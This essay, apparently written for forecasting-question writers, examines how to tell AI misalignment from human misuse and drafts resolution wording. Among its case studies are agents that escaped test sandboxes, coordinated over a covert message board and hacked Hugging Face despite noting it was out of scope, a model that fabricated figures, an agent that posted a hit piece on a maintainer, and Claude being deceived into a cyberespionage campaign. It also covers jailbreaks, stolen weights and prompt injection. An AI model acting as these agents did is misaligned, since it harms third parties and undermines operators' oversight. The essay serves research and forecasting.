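The freight case depends on what the agent had read, and a trace is more useful as evidence of that. A mention of the ambulance service would show that the agent had that information, but the lack of one would prove little, since models leave out things that influenced them. An agent's explanation of its own motive deserves about as much trust as the employee's. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore treat traces as "accounts", a sociologist's term for the explanations people give when someone questions their conduct.

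Question writers can ask about orders, permissions, reports and repeatable behaviour instead of intent. Five such tests are worth considering, though some are better than others and a question doesn't need all of them.

### Did a human ask for the harm, or for a result that entails it?

The evidence here is everything that humans told the agent, including the prompt, any messages during the run, and the standing files in which an operator describes how the agent should behave. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found that such files specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. A harmful post there doesn't necessarily reflect the agent's own aims, because its operator may have configured it to write such posts. The user and the operator hold these records, and the company that serves the model may have copies of whatever the agent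 sent it.

A false answer will usually come from an incomplete record. For example, an operator might show investigators a harmless prompt but leave out the configuration file or a message he sent halfway through the run. A group could also make misalignment look like misuse by claiming it ordered an attack that its agent began on its own.

The second half of the test is there for people who don't spell out what they want. Someone who tells an agent to make sure that nobody can buy from a competitor tomorrow hasn't mentioned an attack, but there is no harmless way to do it. The retailer in the price search asked for wholesale prices, which an agent can collect without breaking into anything. A resolver can compare an instruction with the available ways of carrying it out, and doesn't have to guess what the person was thinking. Suitable wording would be:

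> An event does not count if evidence shows that a human told the AI system, in a prompt, a configuration file or a message during the run, to cause deaths or damage of the kind counted here, or to do something that required such deaths or damage.

This excludes the payment attack and keeps the price search. In a question about deaths, it also keeps the freight case, because the employee asked for an outage that did not require anyone to die. A question writer who would rather exclude everything that began with a criminal order can add "or to attack any person or computer system", but the question will then miss every crime that an agent carried much further than the criminal wanted.

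### Was the act authorised and within scope?

Scope means the actions and systems that an agent's instructions explicitly or implicitly permit. The operator has the permission settings, the passwords it issued and the text of the task. The owner of the affected system has the remaining evidence, which is a list of who had access and the server logs that show how the agent got in.

Two false answers are likely. One treats access as permission, so that anything the agent could reach was something it was allowed to touch. The other comes from a company that gave its agent every password in the building and announces afterwards that it had only ever meant the agent to use two of them. To prevent this, the criteria should refer to permissions that existed before the run. Lemieux and Abouzeid code each act as authorised, unauthorised or unspecified, and the last of these will be common, because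 few people who ask for a price list think to add that the agent must not break into a server. The criteria therefore need a default:

The act must have gone beyond what the person or company that set the task had permitted on record before the run began. When the record neither permits nor prohibits the act, the act meets this test if it used access that the owner of the affected system had not granted.

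The price search passes this test because the supplier never gave the agent access. The gas failure doesn't, because the agent was supposed to be running the pipelines and was running them, though badly. But this test can't replace the one about orders. A criminal can authorise anything he likes, and an agent that stays within his instructions is a tool of misuse, while one that exceeds them has acted against him, even though all of its actions were illegal from the start.

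### Did the system conceal the act from those in charge?

An agent's deception of the people it was working for is the relevant sign that it was working against its own operator. Hiding from the victim is no evidence of this, because any competent cyberattack does that. Comparing the log of what the agent did with the agent's own reports can show whether it deceived them, and the operator or developer normally has both. Lemieux and Abouzeid give an example from OpenAI, where an internal model failed to obtain some county earnings data, then supplied nine figures and claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website.

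Poor supervision can easily be mistaken for concealment. In an experiment at Anthropic, one agent declined part of its research task, and other agents that shared its notebook then did the same. The humans took three days to notice because the usual measures of performance looked normal. Concealment can just as easily be missed because nobody looked for it. In the training runs behind two of the cases that OpenAI has reported, its monitors covered only 20% of samples. Deleted logs are evidence about the operator if the operator told the agent to delete them.

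Concealment works better as supporting evidence than as a requirement. Shah and colleagues explicitly include in misalignment cases where a model causes harm without trying to hide it from humans, and an agent that wrecks a hospital delivery system may well list the break-in among its completed steps. The criteria can say so:

> If logs show that the system deleted or altered records, or gave its operator a false account of its actions, and no human told it to, the resolver will treat this as evidence that it acted against its operator. The resolver will not treat a lack of concealment as evidence to the contrary.

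### Did the operator know of the risk and go ahead?

This test relies on test results, incident tickets, internal emails and any warnings the developer published. Most of these records belong to the developer, which has the most to lose from releasing them, and they tend to come out through courts, regulators or former employees, often years later. A question that closes soon after the event may have to resolve without them.

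Even complete records can mislead about whether an operator knew of a risk. Nearly every AI product carries a warning that it can make mistakes, and if that counts as knowledge, nearly every operator knew. Internal warnings are also common before large incidents. At OpenAI, an internal team had noticed problematic behaviour weeks before agents in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The clause on known risks in Manifold's rogue-AI market could therefore exclude that incident too.

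Since misuse depends on what a human sought, the criteria can stop such knowledge from affecting the answer:

> An operator's knowledge of a risk is not enough to exclude an event. The resolver will exclude it on this ground only if evidence shows that someone deployed the system to cause the harm.

### Does the behaviour recur when one condition changes?

In the hint experiments, Young compared the models' answers with and without the hint instead of asking the models what had influenced them. An investigator can study an incident the same way, by running the same version of the model on the same task many times, with and without one change.

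In the freight case, it would be useful to rerun the scenario after telling the agent that the ambulance service depends on the site. If the agent then leaves the power on, the deaths look like a mistake made in ignorance, but if it still cuts the power, ignorance was not the reason. Changing a different condition would test something else. For example, Anthropic found that clearer signs that an attack was unauthorised made one of its models attack significantly less often. A rerun cannot excuse a human who asked for the harm, because he sought it whether or not the agent would have done the same without him.

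Often only the developer can run the experiment, because it holds the model. Anyone can rerun an open-weight model, but they can't reproduce the original conditions without the operator's tools and data. A developer could also get a reassuring result by testing a newer model or a repaired set-up. The model might recognise the rerun as a test and behave better.

Too few runs will mislead even an honest investigator. In one evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, twenty reruns would show nothing at all about 18% of the time, since (112/122)<sup>20</sup> is about 0.18. The wording should therefore set a minimum:

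> This test applies if the developer or an independent body publishes at least 100 reruns of the task with a plain warning of the harm and 100 without it, using the same model version. The resolver will treat the original act as a mistake only if it occurs less than half as often with the warning as without it.

If the act is as rare as those in the Institute's evaluation, a hundred runs without the warning would produce only about eight examples, so chance could still affect the result. More often, nobody will publish any reruns, and the sentence will have no effect. Of the five tests, this is the only one that examines what caused the behaviour, but it is also the one a resolver is least likely to be able to use.

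### Who acted, and why

Lemieux and Abouzeid give separate grades for attribution and explanation to AI incidents that became public between February and September 2026. The attribution grade is their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions, and the explanation grade is their confidence in the stated reason. The explanation grade can be high only if someone has run a controlled comparison or independently corroborated the reason.

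They also code what happened on six dimensions, and both of them coded every incident independently before settling their differences:

| Dimension | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether the act was authorised, unauthorised or unspecified |
| Visibility | Who could see the act, and whether they could see it at the time or only afterwards |
| Contestability | Whether an accountable human could see and overrule the act at the time |
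| Scope | Whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope |
| Concealment | Whether the act was transparent, covert or accompanied by instructions to conceal it |
| Harm locus | Who suffered the harm |

None of these requires a view about what the agent wanted. Each incident's record also includes the rule the agent broke and whose rule it was, because a user, a developer and an outsider may disagree about whether anything went wrong. The word "operators" in a forecasting question creates the same problem, and the right solution for question writers is also to name the party. Keeping the dimensions separate also prevents some bad inferences, such as discounting a break-in because the agent announced it openly.

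Lemieux and Abouzeid group their incidents into sixteen entries. The grade for attribution is high in thirteen of them, but the grade for explanation is high in only one, medium in seven and low in eight. Even a resolver who accepted medium confidence could rely on the explanation in only eight entries, compared with fifteen for attribution. The one entry with a high grade for explanation is a set of academic experiments on AI systems that set prices, where researchers could vary the conditions.

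The explanation for an incident can also change after it is clear who or what carried it out. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its models' break-ins during security tests were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded in its September assessment that the models' reasoning about this was biased, and it now lists biased reasoning as one of two recurring alignment issues in those incidents. Nobody had doubted that the models carried out the break-ins. A question about whether a Claude model had broken into a real company's systems would therefore have had the same answer in July and September, while one about whether misalignment was the cause could have resolved NO in August and looked wrong by October.

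A question that depends on who acted and what a human ordered will therefore resolve more often than one that depends on intent. But the study's grades for attribution are high partly because it excludes human-directed misuse and incidents known only from press reports. Most of the remaining incidents happened in developers' own training runs and evaluations, where the developer had the logs and knew whose agent it was. A catastrophe is more likely to involve an agent released into the world. The study includes one such incident, and it is the only one with a low grade for attribution.

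### When attribution fails

That entry concerns Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. A post of about 1,100 words attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for operating autonomous agents, and its owner was unknown.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh investigated an AI agent that had published an attack on him. Public records from GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, showed that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. He took this as good evidence that the agent was running by itself, but it remained unclear whether its operator had directed the attack.

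The operator then came forward anonymously, described the project as a social experiment, and claimed he had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. He wrote that his messages were usually five to ten words long, such as an instruction to respond without asking him. He also shared the agent's "soul" file, which describes its personality. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes an instruction not to back down and an invitation to edit the file. He didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so nobody can be sure whether he or the agent wrote them.

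Almost none of this can be verified. In a later post, The Shamblog notes that there are no activity logs beyond GitHub and that the operator may have invented the file. In one line of his denial, as published, he even writes that he "did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently a slip for "did not". He switched between models from several providers, so that no one company had a full picture of what the agent was doing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reported his account, but a second report of an anonymous claim doesn't make it more reliable. He did show that he could post to the agent's blog, which is evidence that he controlled the account but not of what he had told the agent to do.

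Shambaugh put the probability at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The test about orders helps narrow the dispute, because nothing in the published instructions asks for an attack on anyone, and an agent can follow an instruction not to back down while staying polite. If the record is genuine and complete, no human asked for the harm, but the resolver would have to trust the operator on both points.

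People can also pass for agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) separates the two by timing. Agents on Moltbook wake on a schedule, whereas a human may intervene at any moment, so the study measures how much an account's posting rhythm varies and treats a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous activity. This method resembles Shambaugh's use of the GitHub records and has the same weakness. Regular timing suggests that nobody interfered during the run, but someone could still have written the harmful order into a configuration file beforehand.

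*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why victims find it hard to identify an agent's owner. The victim sees the attack and the accounts it came from. The vendor that serves the model logs every request and the customer account behind it, but can't see what the agent does elsewhere. In the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators could attribute the attack only after the victim's investigation and OpenAI's were connected. An attack also looks much the same to the victim whether or not the operator intended the harm.

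Their remedy is to plant a marker. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it, and notes the time. The vendor then searches its logs from around that time for the string and finds the account. A hostile operator could remove such codes from incoming text, so the investigator can instead use several ordinary features of the content, such as the tone and topic of a conversation. In their tests with conversations, the investigator secretly chooses a few features from a list of 30. If the vendor needs to find three of them for a match, an operator must suppress 28 of the 30 to be certain of escaping, and the agent then loses much of the information it needs for its task.

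Chocron and colleagues report that this method traces agents reliably, but its limits matter for resolution. It works only if the agent is still running and reads the planted text. Investigators have no vendor to ask if the operator runs the model on his own hardware, and if he rotates between vendors, each has a record of only part of the activity. A match identifies an account, so investigators must still find out who used it and what they told the agent to do.

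The matplotlib case probably makes attribution look harder than it would be after a catastrophe. Shambaugh had no power to demand records from anyone, whereas a government investigating thousands of deaths could search homes and compel every vendor to hand over its logs. Chocron and colleagues think that existing methods are good enough for individual incidents but hard to apply to a great many of them. However large the investigation, attribution could still fail if an open-weight model ran on a private machine that the operator has since destroyed.

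### Standards of proof

Shambaugh's estimates show that the standard of proof can decide how a question resolves. Suppose a question counts harm done by an AI agent without a human's direction, and an event large enough to qualify leaves the same evidence as the attack on him. If the standard is "more likely than not", his estimate of 75% is enough for YES. If the resolver must be at least 90% sure, or someone must have "unambiguously demonstrated" that the agent acted alone, the question resolves NO. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who grade the case low for attribution, would presumably answer NO to any question that required high confidence.

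Strict wording keeps out rumours, as ProjectVictory wanted, but it also changes what people are forecasting. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a qualifying catastrophe, and a one-in-five chance that the evidence for it would be unambiguous. The right forecast is then 2%, and anyone who reads it as the probability of the catastrophe will underestimate the risk by a factor of five. A "more likely than not" standard misses fewer real cases but admits some that were really misuse. That seems better for a question meant to measure risk, though a writer who wants a YES to serve as proof that something new has happened might reasonably choose the strict wording.

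The standard can apply to each condition separately or to all of them together, and the criteria should specify which. For example, an event might count only if an agent did it, no human directed it, and the agent had enough information to predict the harm. On Shambaugh's figures, the first condition has a probability of 95% and the second, given the first, about 79%. If the third has a probability of 60% given the other two, all three figures are above 50%, but the probability that all the conditions hold is only 45%. Each extra condition lowers that probability further, which is another reason to leave out conditions about motive.

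The burden of proof matters as much as the standard. If a question requires unambiguous proof that no human gave the order, the evidence in the matplotlib case leads to NO. If it counts the event unless there is unambiguous proof that a human did, the same evidence leads to YES. Proving that nobody gave an order is much harder than proving that somebody did, since one surviving message can prove an order and no number of harmless messages can rule one out. A question about misalignment should therefore require positive evidence that an AI agent carried out the act, and treat a human order as an exclusion that also needs evidence:

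> The event counts if an AI agent more likely than not carried out the harmful act outside its permitted scope, unless a human more likely than not asked for the harm. The resolver will judge these two conditions separately, using evidence public at the resolution date, and need not determine why the agent acted.

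## Jailbroken, hijacked and stolen models

Developers train most commercial models to refuse requests for help with serious crimes, so someone who wants to do harm with a model often has to get past that training. One way is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks usually target hosted models, which stay on a vendor's computers while customers use them over the internet. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can instead retrain it until it no longer refuses, or remove its safeguards. A thief who steals the weights of an unreleased model can run it where the developer can't monitor it. A person with no access to a model can still hijack someone else's agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page.

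If someone jailbreaks, hijacks or steals a model and wants the harm that follows, it is misuse. But a question about whether an AI system acted "against" somebody may resolve differently, depending on whom it names. The table assumes that the system does exactly what the person misusing it wants.

| Case | Whom the system obeys | Against its developer? | Against its operator? | Against its user? |
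|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken hosted model | The user | Yes | No if the user is also the operator, otherwise usually yes | No |
| Retrained or stripped open-weight model | Whoever changed it | Depends on who counts as the developer | No | No |
| Stolen weights | The thief | Yes | No | No |
| Prompt injection | The person who planted the instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the criteria require an AI to act against its developer's wishes, they count most of what the question writer wanted to exclude. If they refer to the user's wishes instead, they exclude jailbreaks, models stripped of their safeguards and stolen weights, but they still count prompt injection, because a hijacked agent follows a stranger's instructions against the wishes of everyone with a right to instruct it. If they refer to the operator's wishes, they count both prompt injection and jailbreaks by customers of the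 operator's product. Whichever party the criteria name, they also need to exclude harm that any human sought, including a human with no right to use the system.

### Obeying the user against the developer

A question about an AI system "acting against its operators" has conflicting answers if a man jailbreaks a hosted model and has it shut down a city's water treatment. The model has acted against its developer but not against him.

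The choice of reading matters because people try to misuse hosted models all the time, so a question that accidentally counts jailbreaks may end up mostly measuring them. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for violating the cyber-related parts of its usage policy. Not all of these users had jailbroken a model, and a ban does not imply harm anywhere near the scale of a catastrophe. The true number of offenders is also unknown. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a scheme for assessing how likely people are to use an AI system maliciously, points out that counts of observed misuse suffer from selection effects because the people involved try to keep it secret.

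### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a well-documented example. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its product Claude Code to break into computer systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

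Humans chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Humans had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the choice of what data to take. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes.

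Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, but the company has described what this percentage is a share of in several ways. In its report, the figure is a share of "tactical" work, while the humans' 10 to 20% is a share of total effort. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress about the campaign in December 2025. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he spoke of 80 to 90% of the work that previously required humans, but his written statement uses the figure for the campaign's tasks. If work is measured by time, the humans' share would be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, based on the two examples in the report. A question that required an AI system to do "at least 90% of the work" could therefore resolve either way on the same facts.

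Outside experts doubted the figure for other reasons. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa called the operation "a hybrid model" in which humans supervised the critical decisions. She found 90% hard to believe, partly because Claude had invented passwords and somebody had to correct its errors. Seun Ajao, a data science lecturer, thought much of the account was plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, considered the attacks trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them by itself. The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) used the more cautious label "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

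Other critics objected that they could not check the story. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces by which other defenders could recognise the attacker. When a US senator reacted to the news, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Graham later gave Congress some reasons for blaming China, including the choice of targets and the operators' schedule, which matched Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. He added that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with its partners, but that doesn't help an outside resolver.

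None of these disputes changes the classification as misuse. The critics think humans did more of the work than Anthropic claims, which would make the campaign more clearly misuse. If Anthropic has blamed the wrong country, other humans chose the targets. The dispute over supervision would matter for Eterevsky's market, where an AI disaster counts if a human gives only the order but not if the AI lacks overall control. GTG-1002 falls between those descriptions, and its exact position depends on whether Anthropic or Mitrokotsa is right about how closely humans supervised the AI.

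The evidence about orders is enough to exclude the campaign under the observable tests, because humans named the targets and told Claude to break in. Claude also stayed within the scope its users had set. But the test for concealment gives a false alarm. Claude told its operators that it had obtained passwords which turned out not to work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Nobody had told it to do so, and the suggested wording treats such a false account as evidence that a system acted against its operator. In a way it did, but the operators it misled were the spies, and its errors hindered the intrusions. The criteria should therefore give weight to a false account only if it helped the harm happen or continue.

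Since then, attackers have handed even more of the work to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of operating has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one Russian espionage group, agents rebuilt the malware whenever a security product detected it, and the human stepped in mainly to refine their instructions. In an intrusion by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. Humans still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. If a question counted an attack as the AI's own whenever the model did most of the work, much ordinary cybercrime would soon qualify.

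### Whether a failed safeguard is misalignment

The simplest argument for classifying every harmful jailbreak as misuse is that a human wanted the harm and used the model to cause it. Shah and colleagues also treat resistance to jailbreaks as a defence against misuse, which supports the same classification.

If defeating a safeguard made an attack misalignment, identical attacks could also be classified differently. Suppose two gangs carry out the same attack, one with a jailbroken model and the other with a model that never had safeguards against such work. Only the first gang's attack would count as misalignment, although both gangs wanted and got the same result. According to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), two capable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, lack the guardrails that stop American rivals from being used for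 tasks such as cybersecurity. Adding safeguards against misuse would also cause any misuse that got past them to be classified as misalignment.

The opposing argument is that the developer wanted a model that would not help with mass murder and got one that will if somebody approaches it in the right way. If a stranger talked a human employee into helping with a massacre, the employee would share the blame. Developers also treat resistance to manipulation as partly a property of the model itself. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told the same congressional hearing that his company trains its models on realistic attacks to build "intrinsic resilience". If a clever user can defeat that training, the rest of the model's training may be fragile too. Someone who forecasts misalignment to learn whether alignment training works therefore has good reason to care about jailbreaks.

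This argument is stronger when a user persuades a model to do something it recognises as harmful than when the user lies to it. A locksmith who opens a door for a burglar posing as the owner has made a mistake, but he didn't have bad aims. According to Anthropic, the operators of the GTG-1002 campaign similarly misled Claude, which lacked the wider context. Even this case is uncertain under Shah and colleagues' broad sense of "knowingly", because a model that spends days stealing passwords may have enough information to work out that something is wrong. A resolver would have to judge what the model could have predicted, and good criteria avoid that kind of judgement.

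One compromise is to put defeated safeguards in a separate category. Suppose a forecaster gives 4% to a catastrophe from a system that acts against everyone who instructed it, 9% to one that a human caused by defeating a model's safeguards, and 7% to other misuse. Readers who count defeated safeguards as misalignment can put her probability of a misalignment catastrophe at 13%, and other readers can put it at 4%. But the resolver must then find out whether the model had a relevant safeguard and whether it was defeated. The developer will usually know this best, and may not want to publish it.

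For a question with only YES and NO as answers, treating these cases as misuse seems better. It gives both gangs the same answer, and it relies on what a human asked for, which is easier to establish than why a refusal failed. A writer who wants to know about safeguards can ask a second question about events that the first one excludes. But the exclusion must depend on the harm that the human sought and not on the jailbreak. Otherwise, a user who jailbreaks an agent to make it tell obscene jokes would disqualify everything it does afterwards, including wiping a hospital's records during an unrelated task. Suitable wording for a hosted model would be:

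> An AI system does not act against its operator merely by doing something its developer trained it to refuse. When a human has defeated the system's safeguards, the resolver will exclude the event only if evidence shows that a human asked for the kind of harm counted here, or for something that required such harm.

### Open and stolen weights

When someone retrains an open-weight model, it has two developers. The original developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests and forbidden criminal use in the licence, but it also published the weights knowing that others could undo that training. The person who retrained the model got the behaviour he wanted. If the resolution criteria refer only to the "developer", a terrorist who removes a model's safety training and uses it in an attack could be counted either as turning the model against its developer or as being its developer.

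Treating whoever made the last change as the developer avoids this problem, and it gives a sensible answer when the change goes wrong. Suppose a company retrains an open-weight model to run its warehouses and the result starts sabotaging them. The model is acting against the company that made it what it is, whatever the original developer thinks. The criteria could say:

> For this question, a model's developer is whoever last changed its weights or removed its safeguards. The original developer's licence and usage policy do not affect the resolution.

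Evidence will often be scarce. Goldstein and Sastry list three ways to find out how people misuse AI systems: monitoring by the system's provider, investigations by journalists and other outsiders, and incident databases. The provider can't monitor a model that an attacker runs on his own machine. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign against governments and financial firms in which the attackers used Claude Code together with DeepSeek-v4-pro, a Chinese model. Researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found 13 of the attackers' servers, which held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs. Such logs can show what the humans asked for even if no vendor has a record, but only if the attackers carelessly leave them where others can find them. The campaign involved models from two developers, so a question about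 "the developer's" wishes would need to specify which one.

When a model's weights are stolen, everything the model does for the thief is against the developer's wishes, even if the task is harmless. The thief is both operator and user. The developer may know that somebody has copied its weights without knowing who is running them, and it has commercial reasons not to disclose the theft.

Stolen access is easier to confuse with misalignment. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who stole companies' API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The vendor's logs would have linked those attacks to the key's rightful owner. Chocron and colleagues' proposed method for tracing an agent also ends at an account. A resolver who stopped there would find that a respectable company's account had attacked strangers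 without any order from its staff, which is also what they would find if the company's own agent were misaligned.

The criteria should therefore treat the thief as the operator, but with an exception. If a model copies its own weights to another server, there may be no human thief. Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help it get out is harder, because a human does take part, though the model started it. The following wording covers both:

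> Anyone who runs stolen weights, or uses another party's account without permission, is the system's operator and user for the purposes of this question. This does not apply if an AI system made or arranged the copy without a human first asking it to. In that case, the operator is whoever ran the original.

### Hijacked agents

Chocron and colleagues classify prompt injection as unintentional harm because the hijacked agent's operator did not want it. In their example, an agent reads an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending private data to someone else. This classification suits their purpose, since an innocent operator has no reason to hide from an investigator tracing the agent. But a question writer who borrowed it would count a human's planned attack as unintentional harm. In its 2026 report, Anthropic lists prompt injection of other people's AI systems among the methods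 of opportunistic criminals.

Evidence about a hijacking comes mainly from the planted text and from a record that the agent read it before acting. The attacker can delete the text afterwards, which leaves the only copy in the operator's logs. An operator whose agent has caused serious harm also has a motive to blame an outsider, and could plant the text after the fact. The resolver should therefore ask for evidence of when the agent read the text, and not accept the text alone as proof of a hijacking.

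The planted instructions may also ask for much less than the agent does. For example, a thief's text might tell a hospital's agent to send him a list of patients, and the agent might also shut down the ventilators, causing deaths the thief did not seek. An exclusion for everything that follows a prompt injection would leave out those deaths, even though the agent went beyond both the thief's instructions and the hospital's. In some cases, another AI agent may have written the planted text without any human asking it to.

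The exclusion suggested earlier for human orders covers prompts, configuration files and messages, so it would miss a planted web page. A writer can add:

> An event does not count if evidence shows that a human planted instructions in material the system read before it acted, and that those instructions asked for harm of the kind counted here or for something that required such harm. This applies whether or not the human had any right to instruct the system. Instructions that an AI system wrote exclude an event only if a human asked that system for the harm.

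A question writer who wants to measure how often people lose control of their agents, for any reason, might prefer to count hijackings. That would be a different question, and an attacker could make it resolve YES using an agent with no aims of its own.

### Safeguards that the developer switched off

Developers themselves sometimes weaken a model's refusals to measure what it can do. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. OpenAI had asked the models to find ways to attack systems inside an isolated test environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions.

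Nobody jailbroke, stole or hijacked these models. OpenAI was developer, operator and user at once, so "acting against its operators" means the same thing however "operators" is read. OpenAI asked for attacks only on the test's own targets, which counts against the argument that a company that removes a model's refusals and tells it to hack has sought whatever hacking follows. A criterion that excluded any system "whose safeguards a human had removed" would exclude this incident, even though no human wanted a break-in at Hugging Face.

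The missing refusals do affect what forecasters should infer from such an event. The publicly available version of a model might have declined the task at the start, so a break-in during testing is weaker evidence about products that customers can use. For resolution, the targets that the testers had permitted matter more than the state of the safeguards:

> If a developer or operator weakens or turns off safeguards for a test, the resolver will not treat this as a request for harm outside the test or as permission to act on systems outside it.

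## Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent can do serious damage even when nobody has tampered with it and nobody wants harm. A person sets a harmless or limited goal, and the agent chooses harmful means of reaching it, as in the price search. Many people have such cases in mind when they ask about misalignment. These cases can be hard to classify even though no human sought the harm, because people still argue about what the instructions allowed and how much of the blame belongs to the operator.

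People have made both arguments about the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which investigators have documented unusually well. The damage was far too small to count as a catastrophe, but the intrusion is a good case for testing resolution criteria.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions told agents to use only that vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they used another method. The three researchers examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models,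 and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI built its other limits into the test environment. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, and was supposed to work alone. The agents could install software packages from an internal server called Artifactory.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another messages on the Artifactory server and used flaws in it to reach the internet. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands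 on dozens of the company's servers and copied some private data and code, using previously unknown flaws in its systems and login credentials they had found exposed online.

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI (2026) published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on Artifactory |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
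| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and they advise that the test can continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic brings Artifactory down; OpenAI discovers that they had administrator access, rebuilds the server and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible |
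| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation there |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connects the two events |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

A question that closed on 18 July would have had a confirmed attack but no known operator, so the resolver could not have checked the operator's instructions. Attribution also depended partly on luck, because the alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which the company says was not part of the chain of events that led the agents to Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked those systems, identifying the agents might have taken much longer. A question should therefore set the resolver's deadline some months after the last date on which an event can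 count.

### Whether the agents went rogue

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had "not gone rogue" but had done what it was asked to do and found a way to cheat (Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport agreed. He argued that systems that take this test are meant to get around restrictions and break into servers, and that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness.

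Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far from what OpenAI intended, rather than the model having developed malicious goals. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

OpenAI came to call the behaviour misalignment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", while OpenAI's technical report calls them an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. These descriptions are compatible, because an agent that tries too hard to complete its assigned task can do things its developer never wanted.

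Woodward and Hobbhahn disagree mainly about terminology, since neither thinks the agents wanted to hurt anyone. But the August reports weaken Woodward's claim that the agent did what it was asked. The instructions specified a method, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that they were going beyond the task. One noted that attacking a third party was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but continued. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents joined the attack despite realising it was out of scope and unethical. This meets Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment, which requires knowledge but not malice.

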